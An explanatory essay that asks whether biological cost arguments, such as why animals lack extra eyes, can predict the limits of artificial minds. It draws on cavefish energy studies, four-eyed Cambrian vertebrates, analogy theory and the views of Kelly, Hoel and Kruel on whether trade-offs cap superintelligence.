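# Do biological cost arguments, such as the cost of extra eyes, support predictions about artificial minds?

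## The argument from extra organs and what it would take for it to hold

People have no eyes in the back of the head, although a rear eye would help them notice an attacker or a child running off. The usual explanation is that the extra eye would cost its owner more than it returned. Some writers reason the same way about artificial minds. They infer that a trait evolution did not produce, such as a higher level of intelligence or a certain faculty, costs more than it returns, and so will not appear in machines either. This inference, the *argument from biological cost*, bears both on how capable artificial minds can become and on which drives and faculties they will have.

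Kai Pflug, who writes for the birdwatching site 10,000 Birds, asked why no bird has a third eye, which could give it an all-round view and precise depth perception at once. He answered that a third eye would add weight, could be injured and might spoil the bird's aerodynamics, and that the extra images would need extra brain, which burns a lot of energy. The gain would be small, because two eyes already work well. Pflug calls all this educated guessing. In 2009, a reader of *Scientific American* asked about extra eyes in people, and the biodemographer S. Jay Olshansky replied in *Ask the Experts* that selection does not work towards perfect organs. He added that animals mostly travel forwards, so light-sensitive cells are most useful at the front, and that people can already see behind them by turning their heads. Pflug relies mainly on the burden of an extra eye, whereas Olshansky hardly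 mentions it and relies on how little the eye would add. This difference matters a good deal when someone applies the answer to a machine.

### Where selection stops

*Fitness* is an organism's expected reproductive success, which natural selection tends to raise. An organ can raise fitness by helping the organism get food or detect danger, and can lower it by using energy that could have gone into growth or offspring.

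Many of an organ's costs are *trade-offs*, where improving one trait makes another worse because both depend on the same limited resource. A bird has only two eyes, so it cannot maximize both its field of view and its ability to judge distance. It sees more of its surroundings if its eyes face sideways and judges distance better if they face forwards, as Pflug explains in a companion post.

Whether an animal gains from another eye depends on that eye's marginal benefit and marginal cost. The *marginal benefit* of a trait is the benefit of one more unit of it, such as one more eye or one more gram of brain, and the *marginal cost* is the cost of that unit. Both can differ greatly from the totals. A hawk may benefit more from sight than from anything else it has and still gain almost nothing from a third eye.

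The rule that biologists borrow from economics is that selection favours more of a trait until marginal benefit equals marginal cost. Write B(n) for the benefit of n units, C(n) for their cost, and B(n) − C(n) for the net contribution to fitness. One more unit pays as long as

B(n+1) − B(n) > C(n+1) − C(n).

For a trait that varies smoothly, such as brain mass, the stopping point is where the benefit and cost curves have equal slopes, B′(n) = C′(n). The rule gives a stopping point only if benefits eventually grow more slowly than costs, which seems a fair assumption for eyes. The biologist Stafstrom, who studied a web-building spider with unusually large eyes, says in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *What big eyes you have! Spider adaptation widened dietary net* that as an eye grows, its cost rises out of proportion to the little extra information it provides.

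Suppose an animal's first pair of eyes adds 30% to the food it would find with no eyes. A second pair adds 4% of that same eyeless amount, a third 0.5% and a fourth 0.05%. Growing and running each pair at first uses food equal to 5% of the eyeless amount, and this then falls to 0.1%.

| Pair of eyes | Added food | Net gain if a pair costs 5% | Net gain if a pair costs 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | +25% | +29.9% |
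| Second | 4% | −1% | +3.9% |
| Third | 0.5% | −4.5% | +0.4% |
| Fourth | 0.05% | −4.95% | −0.05% |

At the higher biological cost, selection favors only one pair of eyes. When the cost is one-fiftieth as high, selection also favors a second and third pair, but the limit on the number of pairs rises only slightly and does not disappear.

An observer who found the animal in the table with a single pair of eyes could infer that a second pair would return less than it cost, but could not work out either figure. Nor could they conclude that a second pair would be useless, since it would bring in 4% more food. When an animal stops adding to a trait, the next unit would usually still help, but not enough to cover its cost *in that animal*. Predicting where a machine will stop requires knowing the benefit and the cost separately, so the absence alone is not enough.

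### The argument in steps

With X standing for an organ, a faculty, a drive or a further amount of intelligence, the argument from biological cost runs as follows.

1. Evolution has not produced X in animals.
2. The reason is that X costs more than it returns.
3. Machines face the same costs and returns.
4. So machines will lack X.

Extra eyes illustrate this pattern, and the eye version has no known author. People who seriously apply the reasoning to machines usually apply it to intelligence. If the argument worked, it would be a reason to doubt that anyone can build a *superintelligence*, the usual name for a mind that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks that matter for acting in the world. The core of the argument appears in *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?*, a question posted on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The questioner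 argues that humans dominate the planet almost entirely through intelligence, so evolution should have selected hard for it until the returns diminished, and asks why anyone should be confident that the point of diminishing returns lies far beyond the human peak.

This argument already has a gap, because all humans, clever or not, share the benefits of the species' dominance, while selection acts mainly on how a larger brain benefits the individual who has to feed it. Brains could therefore stop evolving to be larger well short of the size that would serve humanity best.

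The same marginal rule can also support an argument for increasing returns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied it to the fossil record in his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. According to the summary posted as *New report*, he takes the growth of hominid brains over time as evidence that the marginal fitness returns on brain size were increasing, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved and each added gram could do more. The LessWrong questioner considers where that growth stopped, while Yudkowsky considers the period before it stopped. Both could be right, since an added gram of brain may have benefited humans more than any of their ancestors, and growth may still have ended when the fitness cost of another gram matched its benefit.

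Premise 2 is easy to accept too quickly, because animals lack some features for reasons unrelated to cost. Sometimes selection could not reach X. Evolution works by small changes to existing bodies, and even an excellent design may have no series of workable intermediate steps leading to it. The way bodies develop further limits which changes are possible. In a LessWrong discussion of a rear eye for humans, *Could humans have evolved a parietal eye (or perhaps a "pineal eye")*, one participant gives the example of a centipede with forty segments. It can lose many legs and keep walking, but a mutation that removes the legs from only the twenty-seventh segment is very unlikely, because a few rounds of cell division produce all the segments and the DNA contains no list of them to edit. Another participant objects that a single change in a regulatory gene can sometimes duplicate a whole structure,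 so how hard a feature is to reach is a matter of degree. Pflug also treats the reworking of the embryo as a separate reason from weight and energy. If it is the true reason why birds lack a third eye, then the absence is not evidence about what a third eye would cost.

X may also have been no use to that animal in the life it led. No prehistoric mammal could read bar codes, because there were no bar codes. Taken literally, premise 2 still holds in this case, since any cost exceeds a benefit of zero. But the explanation then lies in the animal's surroundings, so it applies only to machines in similar surroundings. Olshansky's answer about the swivelling head is a milder example, since a rear eye adds little to a creature with a flexible neck but might add a lot to a device bolted to a wall.

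Cost does not always explain why animals lack a particular arrangement of eyes. An animal could get all-round vision from one eye at the front of its head and another at the back. Mark Changizi, writing for Science 2.0, points out that no animal has this layout, although side-facing pairs are common. Both layouts have two eyes, so the cost of an eye cannot explain the difference, and Changizi looks for the reason in what side-facing eyes can see.

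### When an analogy supports a prediction

Premise 3 extends the conclusion from animals to machines by analogy. An analogical argument starts from known similarities between two systems and infers a further one. Philosophers call the familiar system the *source* and the other the *target*; here the source is animals and the target is artificial minds. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as holding when the same system of relations applies to two sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. The difference between cells and silicon is therefore not in itself an objection, but the relation between a feature's cost, benefit and absence must be the same in animals and artificial minds.

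In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed a way of sorting the points of comparison in an analogy, and it is still used. The *positive analogy* is the set of properties that the source and target share, and the *negative analogy* is the set on which they differ. The *neutral analogy* covers the properties of the source that nobody yet knows whether the target has. Her stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* repeats, compares gas molecules to billiard balls. Both have mass, so mass belongs to the positive analogy. Colour belongs to the negative analogy because billiard balls have it and molecules do not.

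Every prediction by analogy relies on something in the neutral part turning out to be positive. It may turn out negative instead, even after a run of successful predictions. Niels Bohr's model of the atom fitted hydrogen well, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its neutral analogies proved negative when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron.

The similarities and differences between brains and artificial neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numerical settings) are easy to sort in this way. Both use energy, take in information and act on it, and many small changes shaped both. But a network does not eat, its size is not limited by having to pass through a pelvis at birth, and it can run as many identical copies. The argument sets out to predict whether an added faculty stops being worth the resources it uses at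 about the same point in both, and that question belongs to the neutral analogy.

A single difference can defeat an analogy, however many similarities remain, if the inference depends on it. The philosopher John Norton describes an example in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Heat resembles a fluid in that it flows from where there is more of it to where there is less, and physicists once concluded from such similarities that heat, like a fluid, is never created or destroyed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had refuted that conclusion by showing that heat and work can be converted into each other.

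Hesse therefore asked for a causal connection. The shared properties must help cause the predicted property, and if the differences include something that tends to prevent it, the argument is weak or worthless however many similarities there are. Paul Bartha, who has developed the fullest recent theory of analogy, turned this into two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out. The first, *prior association*, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the predicted property. The second, *potential for generalization*, requires reason to think that a connection of that sort might exist in the target too. It also requires that no known difference undercut that connection at a point that matters.

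Bartha's conditions apply to different premises of the argument from biological cost. Prior association applies to premise 2, where someone must show that animals lack X because of its cost, not because evolution had no path to X or X had no use. Potential for generalization applies to premise 3, and no one can check it until the cost is specified. Pflug's list of costs for a third eye includes aerodynamic drag, which matters to a bird but not to a program in a data centre. It also includes the work of processing another stream of images, which has an obvious counterpart in any machine that sees. The absence of a third eye can therefore support a prediction about machines if the processing explains it, but not if the drag does.

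Norton doubts that conditions like Bartha's can form a general test. He argues that each refinement of the template still leaves something to intuition, and that a good analogy holds because of a particular fact about the two systems, which people have to discover by investigation. The disagreement makes little practical difference here. On Norton's account, the analogy would hold because the same schedule of costs and returns applies to animals and machines, and on Bartha's account, a critic would look for where the schedules differ.

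In Bartha's defence of analogical reasoning, even a successful analogy shows only that its conclusion is *prima facie* plausible, meaning that it might be right and so deserves investigation. A forecast that machines will lack some faculty is a much stronger claim.

### How much an absence proves

A probability calculation gives a feel for the size of the evidence. Suppose that someone has no idea whether X would be useful to machines, taking "useful" to mean worth its price, and puts the chance at 50%. They then learn that no animal has X. If X is useless to machines, let the probability that animals lack it be 0.9. (It falls short of 1 because animals have plenty of things, such as stomachs, for which a machine has no use.) If X is useful to machines, let the probability that animals lack it be 0.8. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

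P(useless, given absence) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The discovery moves the estimate only from 50% to 53%, because the absence was almost equally likely either way, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8.

Modest assumptions produce the figure of 0.8. For an animal to have a faculty that would be useful to a machine, its body must be able to sustain the faculty, natural selection must be able to produce it, and it must be useful in that animal's life. If these conditions are independent and have chances of 60%, 60% and 55%, the chance that all three hold is about 20%. That leaves an 80% probability that animals lack the faculty even though machines would benefit from it. If each chance is instead 95%, the probability of absence drops to about 14%, and finding that animals lack X raises the estimate that X is useless from 50% to 86%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate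 why an absence in nature is strong evidence about machines only for traits that animals could easily have sustained, evolved and used.

Everyone already knew that people lack rear eyes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-standing problem about how a fact that is already known can raise a probability. The calculation avoids this problem by measuring how much the fact would change the probability for someone who had just learned it.

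### What machines pay, and three views

A machine mind takes computing power both to train and to use, much as an animal needs resources both to grow an eye and to run it. Developers train most current systems by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that most reduces its error. *Inference cost* is the computing power needed to run the trained model. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that these costs, and the process that responds to them, are similar enough to an animal's that both processes would stop at the same point.

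Some writers think biological cost arguments do support predictions about artificial minds, because trade-offs limit every mind, whatever it is made of. Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, disputes the assumption that intelligence can expand without limit. Alexander Kruel suggests in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* that a rational machine might do better to spend its resources on, say, better sensors than on more intelligence. Others hold that the costs are specific to biology, and that the particular circumstances in which we evolved can often explain why we lack a supposed improvement. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg call the demand for such an explanation the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. On a third view, physics and the problems themselves constrain every mind, so a limit applies to machines if it comes from the speed of light or the difficulty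 of a task, but not if it comes from the scarcity of food.

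## What extra eyes cost animals, and why most vertebrates have two

The argument from biological cost starts with extra eyes. Biologists have measured part of the cost of an eye, mostly in flies and fish. Palaeontologists have also found early vertebrates with four eyes, which raises the question of why later ones ended up with two.

### The running cost of an eye

An eye uses energy even in the dark. A photoreceptor, the cell that turns light into an electrical signal, has to keep a voltage across its outer membrane. Charged atoms, or ions, leak through the membrane and would soon drain the voltage, so molecular pumps keep using ATP, the cell's fuel, to move them back. Niven and Laughlin (2008), in *Energy limitation as a selective pressure on the evolution of sensory systems*, reviewed measurements on flies, rabbits and rats and identified this pumping as a photoreceptor's main use of energy.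 A fly's photoreceptor uses about a quarter as much energy in darkness as in the brightest light, whereas a camera uses none when it is off. The blowfly's retina accounts for an estimated 8% of the energy the insect uses at rest.

Better photoreceptors are also less efficient. To register fainter or faster changes in light, a cell needs more receptor molecules and more ion channels, and its pumps use more energy for every channel that opens. Niven and colleagues (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, found that a small increase in the information a photoreceptor can handle takes a proportionally larger increase in energy. A better photoreceptor therefore uses more energy for each bit of information, and it also uses more to stay ready in the dark. Selection should therefore limit an eye's performance to roughly what the animal needs.

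Brain tissue must then process the signal, and an animal cannot easily reduce its brain's energy use. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its resting energy, though vision uses only part of that. During simulated dives, Weddell seals greatly reduce blood flow to the heart, liver and pancreas, and partly reduce it to the retina, but Niven and Laughlin report no reduction to the cortex or cerebellum.

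An eye also takes up room, and the animal has to carry it. Heras and Laughlin (2026), in *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*, express these burdens as volume. They take the space an insect's eye fills and add an extra volume to represent the energy its photoreceptors use. In the compound eyes of insects active by day, the photoreceptors take up 40–80% of the volume. The size of the energy term is uncertain because data are scarce, and the range they model starts at zero. Pflug also worried about injury to a bird's third eye, but none of these studies quantifies that risk.

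### What blindness saves a cavefish

An eye is useless in a dark cave but still uses energy. The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, has eyes in surface rivers and has lost them in caves, and the two forms can still interbreed. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) measured how much energy the sighted form uses for vision. They removed the brains and eyes from both forms, kept the organs alive by flushing artificial blood over them, and calculated energy use from the difference in oxygen demand (Milius, *Loss of vision meant energy savings for cavefish*). In a 1-gram juvenile, the eyes and the optic tectum, a part of the brain that handles vision, accounted for 15% of resting metabolism. In an 8.5-gram fish they accounted for 5%, because the body grows faster than the eyes and brain.

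Biologists reacted differently to the 15%. In Lund University's *Large eyes come at a high cost*, the researchers call it much higher than expected, and Damian Moran attributes the loss of the eyes to their energy cost "without a doubt". William Jeffery, who studies the same species at the University of Maryland, told Milius that he would have expected a larger difference if energy were a key cause. An earlier experiment by Moran's team gives Jeffery some support. *Eyeless Mexican cavefish save energy by eliminating the circadian rhythm in metabolism* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2014) found that cavefish save 27% of their energy by doing without the daily rise in metabolism that surface fish have. For a larger fish, that is several times the energy saved by losing its eyes.

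Measuring the cost of eyes does not establish why they disappeared. Charles Darwin could not imagine how useless eyes would harm an animal in the dark, so he attributed their loss to disuse. Niven and Laughlin answer that neural tissue uses energy even in the dark. However, a modern version of Darwin's explanation works even if eyes cost nothing. Mutations that damage eyes keep arising. Selection removes them on the surface but not in a cave, where some spread through the population by chance, a process called *genetic drift*.

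The balance between chance and selection depends on the size of the population. If a mutation changes fitness by a fraction s, and N is the effective number of breeding animals, then the mutation's chance of spreading to the whole population, relative to that of a mutation with no effect, is about

S / (1 − e^(−S)), where S = 4Ns.

*Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* (Rétaux and Casane, 2013) gives the example of a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1%. It is 0.58 times as likely as a neutral mutation to take over a population of 250, but only 0.00045 times as likely in a population of 2,500. By the same formula, a mutation that shrank the eyes and raised fitness by 1% through the energy saved would be ten times as likely as a neutral one to take over the smaller population. A modest energy saving could therefore outweigh drift in a small cave population, although saving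 a given percentage of resting metabolism does not necessarily raise fitness by the same percentage.

### Eye loss as a side effect

Jeffery proposed another explanation in the early 2000s. Many genes affect several parts of the body at once, which biologists call *pleiotropy*. Selection in the cave may have favoured genes that improved other senses but also damaged the eyes.

The way the eyes disappear makes this plausible. A cavefish embryo starts to grow an eye, which after one day is only slightly smaller than a surface fish's. Then the lens cells die, the retina stops growing, and the adult is left with a cyst under the skin. When Yamamoto and Jeffery transplanted lenses between embryos, a surface fish's lens rescued the cavefish's eye, and a cavefish's lens made the surface fish's eye degenerate, according to Rétaux and Casane. The defects in both lens and retina trace back to *Hedgehog*,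 a gene that helps lay out the early embryo and is active over a wider area in cavefish. *Trade-offs in cavefish sensory capacity* reports that cavefish also have more taste buds and larger olfactory bulbs, the brain regions for smell. If a change in a gene like *Hedgehog* improved the other senses enough, selection would have favoured it even if eyes had used no energy.

Behaviour may have contributed in the same way. Some sighted surface fish are weakly attracted to vibrations, a foraging behaviour that is useful to cavefish. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* reports that these fish outcompete their neighbours in darkness but not in light.

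Genetic evidence makes drift alone unlikely. Geneticists have located several stretches of DNA that influence eye size in the tetra, and at every one the cave version makes the eye or lens smaller. Drift should have produced both increases and decreases, as it seems to have done for the number of pigment cells. For *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations* (2023), Rachel Moran, Richards and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 248 fish from 18 cave and eight surface populations. They found that the cave form had evolved at least twice and that genes for eye development showed signs of selection in cave populations. The selected variants date from 150,000–190,000 generations ago, about when the fish entered the caves.

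This evidence doesn't distinguish Damian Moran's explanation from Jeffery's, because a gene for eye development can spread because of its other effects. Similarly, selection favours smaller eyes in cave populations of the crustacean *Gammarus minus* and larger eyes in spring populations, but *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint* describes the reason as unclear. Rétaux and Casane conclude that drift, direct selection against eyes and indirect selection through other traits all contributed to eye loss. Saving energy is probably one reason cavefish became blind, but how much it contributed is unknown.

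### Early vertebrates with four eyes

Cavefish show what happens to eyes that have become useless, but the fossil record now has an example of vertebrates with extra eyes that worked. Myllokunmingids, the earliest known vertebrates, were jawless, fish-like animals about an inch long that lived around 518 million years ago. In *Four camera-type eyes in the earliest vertebrates from the Cambrian Period* (*Nature*), Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that these animals had four camera-type eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image onto a retina.

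The team had six specimens of *Haikouichthys ercaicunensis* and four rock slabs, each with a shoal of a second, as yet unnamed species. All came from the Chengjiang fossil beds near Kunming in southern China. According to Cong's *Reporting Summary* for the paper, such fossils are extremely rare, and these were all the team could get after more than five years of fieldwork.

The head typically shows four dark spots, a large one on each side and two small ones between them. Earlier researchers thought the large spots were eyes and the small ones were nasal sacs. Electron microscopy showed that the small spots contain melanosomes, tiny packets of the pigment melanin, which in living vertebrates form a light-absorbing layer at the back of the eye. In each species, the melanosomes in the small spots have the same shapes as those in the large eyes, only oval in *Haikouichthys* and both oval and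 cylindrical in the unnamed species. The researchers also looked for traces of melanin with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass.

The small spots also contain oval impressions, which Lei and colleagues interpret as lenses. According to Sciency Thoughts' *Did the earliest Vertebrates have four eyes?* (2026), each lens is about a fifth the size of its retina, and the small eyes of *Haikouichthys* are 0.16–0.24 millimetres across. Nasal sacs have no lenses and no such layer of pigment, so the case that the spots are eyes is strong. We don't know how good the images from these eyes were.

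Smithsonian magazine's *The Earliest Known Vertebrates Had Four Eyes* reports that Tetsuto Miyashita, a palaeobiologist at the Canadian Museum of Nature, is not fully convinced and questions whether so many prominent eyes on one head make sense. His question relies on an intuition about costs and benefits, which is weaker evidence than a lens in the right place.

Lei and colleagues identify the small pair with the *pineal complex*, two organs (the pineal and the parapineal) that grow from the same part of the embryonic brain as the main eyes. Other living and extinct animals suggest how this pair shrank. *Euphanerops*, a jawless fish from more than 100 million years later, still had two pigmented patches between its eyes. Living lampreys have a pineal eye and a smaller parapineal eye, both with working retinas but no lenses. *Sacabambaspis*, an early relative of the jawed vertebrates, had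 two openings in the skull for these organs, and the later galeaspids had one. In mammals, the pineal gland lies deep inside the brain, receives its information about light from the main eyes and releases melatonin, the hormone that regulates sleep. Some lizards still have a light-sensitive third eye on top of the head.

These animals belong to different branches of the family tree, so they illustrate stages of reduction rather than a line of descent. The equipment for forming images disappeared while the simpler job of tracking day and night continued. This pattern fits a cost explanation reasonably well, but it fits the decay of unused parts equally well.

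### How vertebrates came to have a pair

A month after the *Nature* paper appeared, Dan-Eric Nilsson of Lund University, Tom Baden of the University of Sussex and their colleagues proposed in *Current Biology* that the two eyes of vertebrates evolved from a single one (described in Zimmer 2026, *New York Times*). Under their hypothesis, the ancestors of vertebrates lived mostly buried in the sea floor about 560 million years ago and filtered food from the water. On top of the head they had one patch of light-sensitive cells, which set their body clocks and helped them judge their position. Some descendants began to swim. Cups formed on the left and right of the patch and detected the direction of light, which let the animal tell when it was tipping over. The cups later moved to the sides of the head, gained new neural connections and became eyes that formed images, while the central part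 of the organ became the pineal complex.

The hypothesis accounts for an oddity of vertebrate eyes. Their main light-detecting cells are *ciliary*, whereas those of insects and octopuses are *rhabdomeric*, as Nilsson explained to Ars Technica in *Why are vertebrate eyes so different from those of other animals?* (2026). The abstract of the preprint, *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry*, adds that the vertebrate retina combines cells from both lineages. It proposes that the burrowing ancestor had lost an older pair of side eyes, and that the surviving central organ already contained both types. Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist at Berkeley who was not involved in the work, told Zimmer that the question was still unsettled. He suggested comparing cells from the pineal gland and the retina across many species, and Baden's group has begun to do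 so in zebrafish.

If the hypothesis is right, changes in how animals lived affected their number of eyes more than once. A buried animal lost its side eyes, and *How a one‑eyed creature gave rise to our modern eyes* (2026) connects the new pair with the return to active swimming. Both changes are consistent with a balance of costs and benefits. But the new eyes grew out of whatever organ was left, and in a body with matching left and right sides, an organ that forms on one side will usually form on both. Two eyes would then be unsurprising, regardless of what a third might cost.

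The hypothesis did not predict a second pair of camera eyes, and the two research groups explain that pair differently. Jakob Vinther, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, says early vertebrates were small and hunted by large invertebrates, so a very wide field of view helped them survive. He told Zimmer that their descendants no longer needed "distributed vision" as they moved up the food chain. New Atlas' *The world’s oldest known vertebrates had two pairs of eyes* likewise links the change to a shift from filter feeding to hunting.

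Nilsson suggests that a spare set of genes could have produced a spare pair of eyes, since some studies indicate that the whole genome doubled early in vertebrate evolution. The review *Vision and retina evolution* had already proposed that such duplications allowed the side eyes and the pineal organ to become different from each other, but it could not rule out that older animals had the various cell types and some lineages lost them.

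The two explanations are compatible, because duplication could have supplied the eyes and predators could have made them worth keeping. Neither involves a rise in the cost of the second pair. In terms of the marginal rule, the benefit in Vinther's account fell until it no longer covered the cost, which may never have changed. His account leaves unexplained why sardines and mice, which are prey, have only two eyes. Perhaps their sideways-facing eyes give them a wide enough view, or perhaps their ancestors lost the extra pair and there is no longer an easy way for the embryo to rebuild it.

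Animals can at least sometimes re-evolve a lost eye. *Saniwa*, an extinct relative of the monitor lizards that lived in Wyoming about 49 million years ago, had four eyes, including a pineal and a parapineal eye, although its more recent ancestors had only three. Large numbers of eyes are common among invertebrates. Most spiders have eight. Box jellyfish have 24 but no central brain, and 16 of these eyes are simple pits and slits.

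Animals can probably support such numbers of eyes because the eyes are small or simple. Halving an eye's diameter cuts its volume to one eighth. If the energy used for vision, including by brain tissue, rose in proportion to eye volume, a second pair of eyes with half the diameter would add only about 2% to the resting metabolism of the 1-gram tetra, whose first pair accounts for 15%. The energy an extra eye requires therefore depends heavily on what kind of eye it is.

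### Stories told after the fact

Luntz (2026), in *Among The Earliest Known Vertebrates Some Had 4 Eyes*, writes that "there must have been a price to pay for the extra orbs", since otherwise people would still have them. He presumes that the cost was the energy used by the eyes and by the neurons that combined their images. This guess is reasonable, but Luntz infers the cost from the fact that people lack the extra eyes, and the same reasoning would assign a cost to any organ that any animal ever lost.

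In 1979 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked this habit in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Any dome supported by rounded arches has spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches. Those in St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of a similar mistake when they divided an animal into traits, assumed that selection had shaped each trait for its present use, and made up a new story whenever the old one failed. They also criticized appeals to trade-offs, because anyone who finds a poorly designed part can say that the defect must benefit the animal elsewhere. They wanted biologists to consider other explanations, including the limits that ancestry and embryonic development set on a body.

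Biologists can answer this criticism for some traits by measuring the cost separately, as Damian Moran and his colleagues did, instead of deducing it from the trait's absence. They can also look for the same change in many kinds of animal. Niven and Laughlin collect cases in which a sense became less useful and its organs shrank. Mole rats that live underground have tiny eyes beneath the skin. An extinct goat-like animal that lived on Mediterranean islands, away from mainland predators, had smaller eye sockets than its mainland relatives. Laboratory fruit flies do not need sight to find food or mates, and the longer a stock has been in captivity, the smaller its flies' eyes are.

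Repeated eye loss in cave animals is weaker evidence for energy saving than it first appears, because unused genes decay in every cave. *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes* (2025) found 13 broken light-related genes in one lineage of the American southern cavefish and 25 in another, the sort of uneven damage that decay would cause. Niven and Laughlin's collection includes stronger evidence from certain ant queens. After her mating flight, a queen removes her wings and digs a nest underground, and visual regions of her brain shrink. This happens within one ant's life, so accumulated mutations do not explain it, but saving energy might.

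The energy and disuse explanations for eye loss also predict different effects of food supply. Bat droppings make a few caves rich in food. If energy drives the loss of eyes, fish should lose them more slowly in those caves than in caves where food is scarce, whereas decay through disuse should occur at the same rate in both, given populations of similar size.

The energy that eyes use is thus a good partial explanation of why they disappear once they are useless. It explains less well why vertebrates went from four eyes to two, because the scientists who study that change attribute it to a falling benefit and a chance supply of genes, and nobody can measure the metabolism of an extinct myllokunmingid. It is still a guess that energy use explains why birds and people lack a third eye, because the most careful measurements available are of eyes that animals already have.

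## The view that trade-offs limit every mind

Living tissue has to feed itself and a machine does not, so the energy an eye uses may be irrelevant to machines. Kevin Kelly, Erik Hoel and Alexander Kruel have each argued for a version of the view that trade-offs still limit any mind, whatever it is made of. On this view, a mind can get better at one kind of thinking only by getting worse at another or by using more resources than the improvement is worth.

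### Many dimensions of intelligence

Kelly, a technology writer, set out his version in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. He first rejects the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses near the top and machines about to climb past them. Evolution has no such ladder, since every living species has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. Kelly knows of no evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, far more than any person could. He concludes that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of cognition, each with its own scale.

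Kelly also argues that engineers cannot optimize every dimension of a design at once ("You can only have tradeoffs"), and he sees no evidence that thinking is exempt. A mind built to do everything would resemble a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably but each one worse than a tool made for it. He expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, as calculators already do, but "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with two centuries of industrial machines, which as a class can outrun people and lift more, though no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

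Kelly also expects every dimension of intelligence to be finite, because temperature, speed, space and time are all finite as far as science knows. He asks what evidence we have that the limit is far beyond us: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" The question is fair, but he has no measurement showing that the limit is near the human level.

He also thinks that having many dimensions makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase, but that doesn't follow. If one mind scores higher than another on every dimension, it is smarter however anyone weights them. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) compares intelligence to physical strength, which also combines many abilities. It may be impossible to say whether Mike Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, but Tyson is certainly stronger than the blogger's grandmother. The word "strength" is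 useful because physical abilities tend to go together, and mental abilities do too. Verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3 on both parts of the test.

Kelly's claim that abilities are uneven is better supported. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2026) proposes that any intelligence has a direction as well as a magnitude. But an intelligence with an unfamiliar direction can still have a very large magnitude, and the dimensions Kelly describes do not by themselves limit that magnitude.

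### An organism that wins everywhere

Hoel, a neuroscientist, published his essay in July 2017 and has since revised it on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He thinks most of Kelly's objections come from one idea, that intelligence is adaptation to some subset of all possible problems, much as fitness is adaptation to an environment.

Hoel asks the reader to imagine a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature living there. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal known for surviving extreme conditions), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Nobody could build such an organism, though it is easy to define. Hoel thinks the same is true of superintelligence. He writes that no single brain or network plays perfect Go, instantly finds two matching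 pixels in the noise on a TV screen, moves with agility, tells a funny story, bluffs at poker, factors immense numbers and also plans world domination.

He also argued that even if someone built a mind that did fairly well at everything, specialists that gave up some abilities to maximize others would outcompete it. He thought this was already happening to human generalists. His example from AI was a study by Togelius, whose team ran various game-playing programs on a range of computer games. No program did well on all of them, although the games were fairly similar.

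### Whether more intelligence is worth buying

Kruel's argument in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* is closest to the marginal rule. He compares intelligence to a searchlight for discoveries that nobody knew to look for. A brighter light speeds up discovery only if its reach grows faster than the distance between discoveries. Kruel suspects that each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder to find and require more computation. At some point, a rational machine would do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it already had, or to use its resources for more efficient sensors.

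That would stop the growth of intelligence only while better sensors were more useful than added intelligence. Sensors produce data that has to be processed, which is why Pflug included extra brain in what a bird would need for a third eye. Once a machine had better sensors, another unit of intelligence might return more than it did before. Kruel writes that "we simply don't know" whether intelligence quickly hits diminishing returns, so his argument is a reason to doubt an explosive rise, not a prediction of where growth would stop.

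He also suggests that a general mind may do each task less efficiently than a program with a single ability. The program can settle into the best way of using that ability, whereas the general mind may need some noise and slack to stay flexible.

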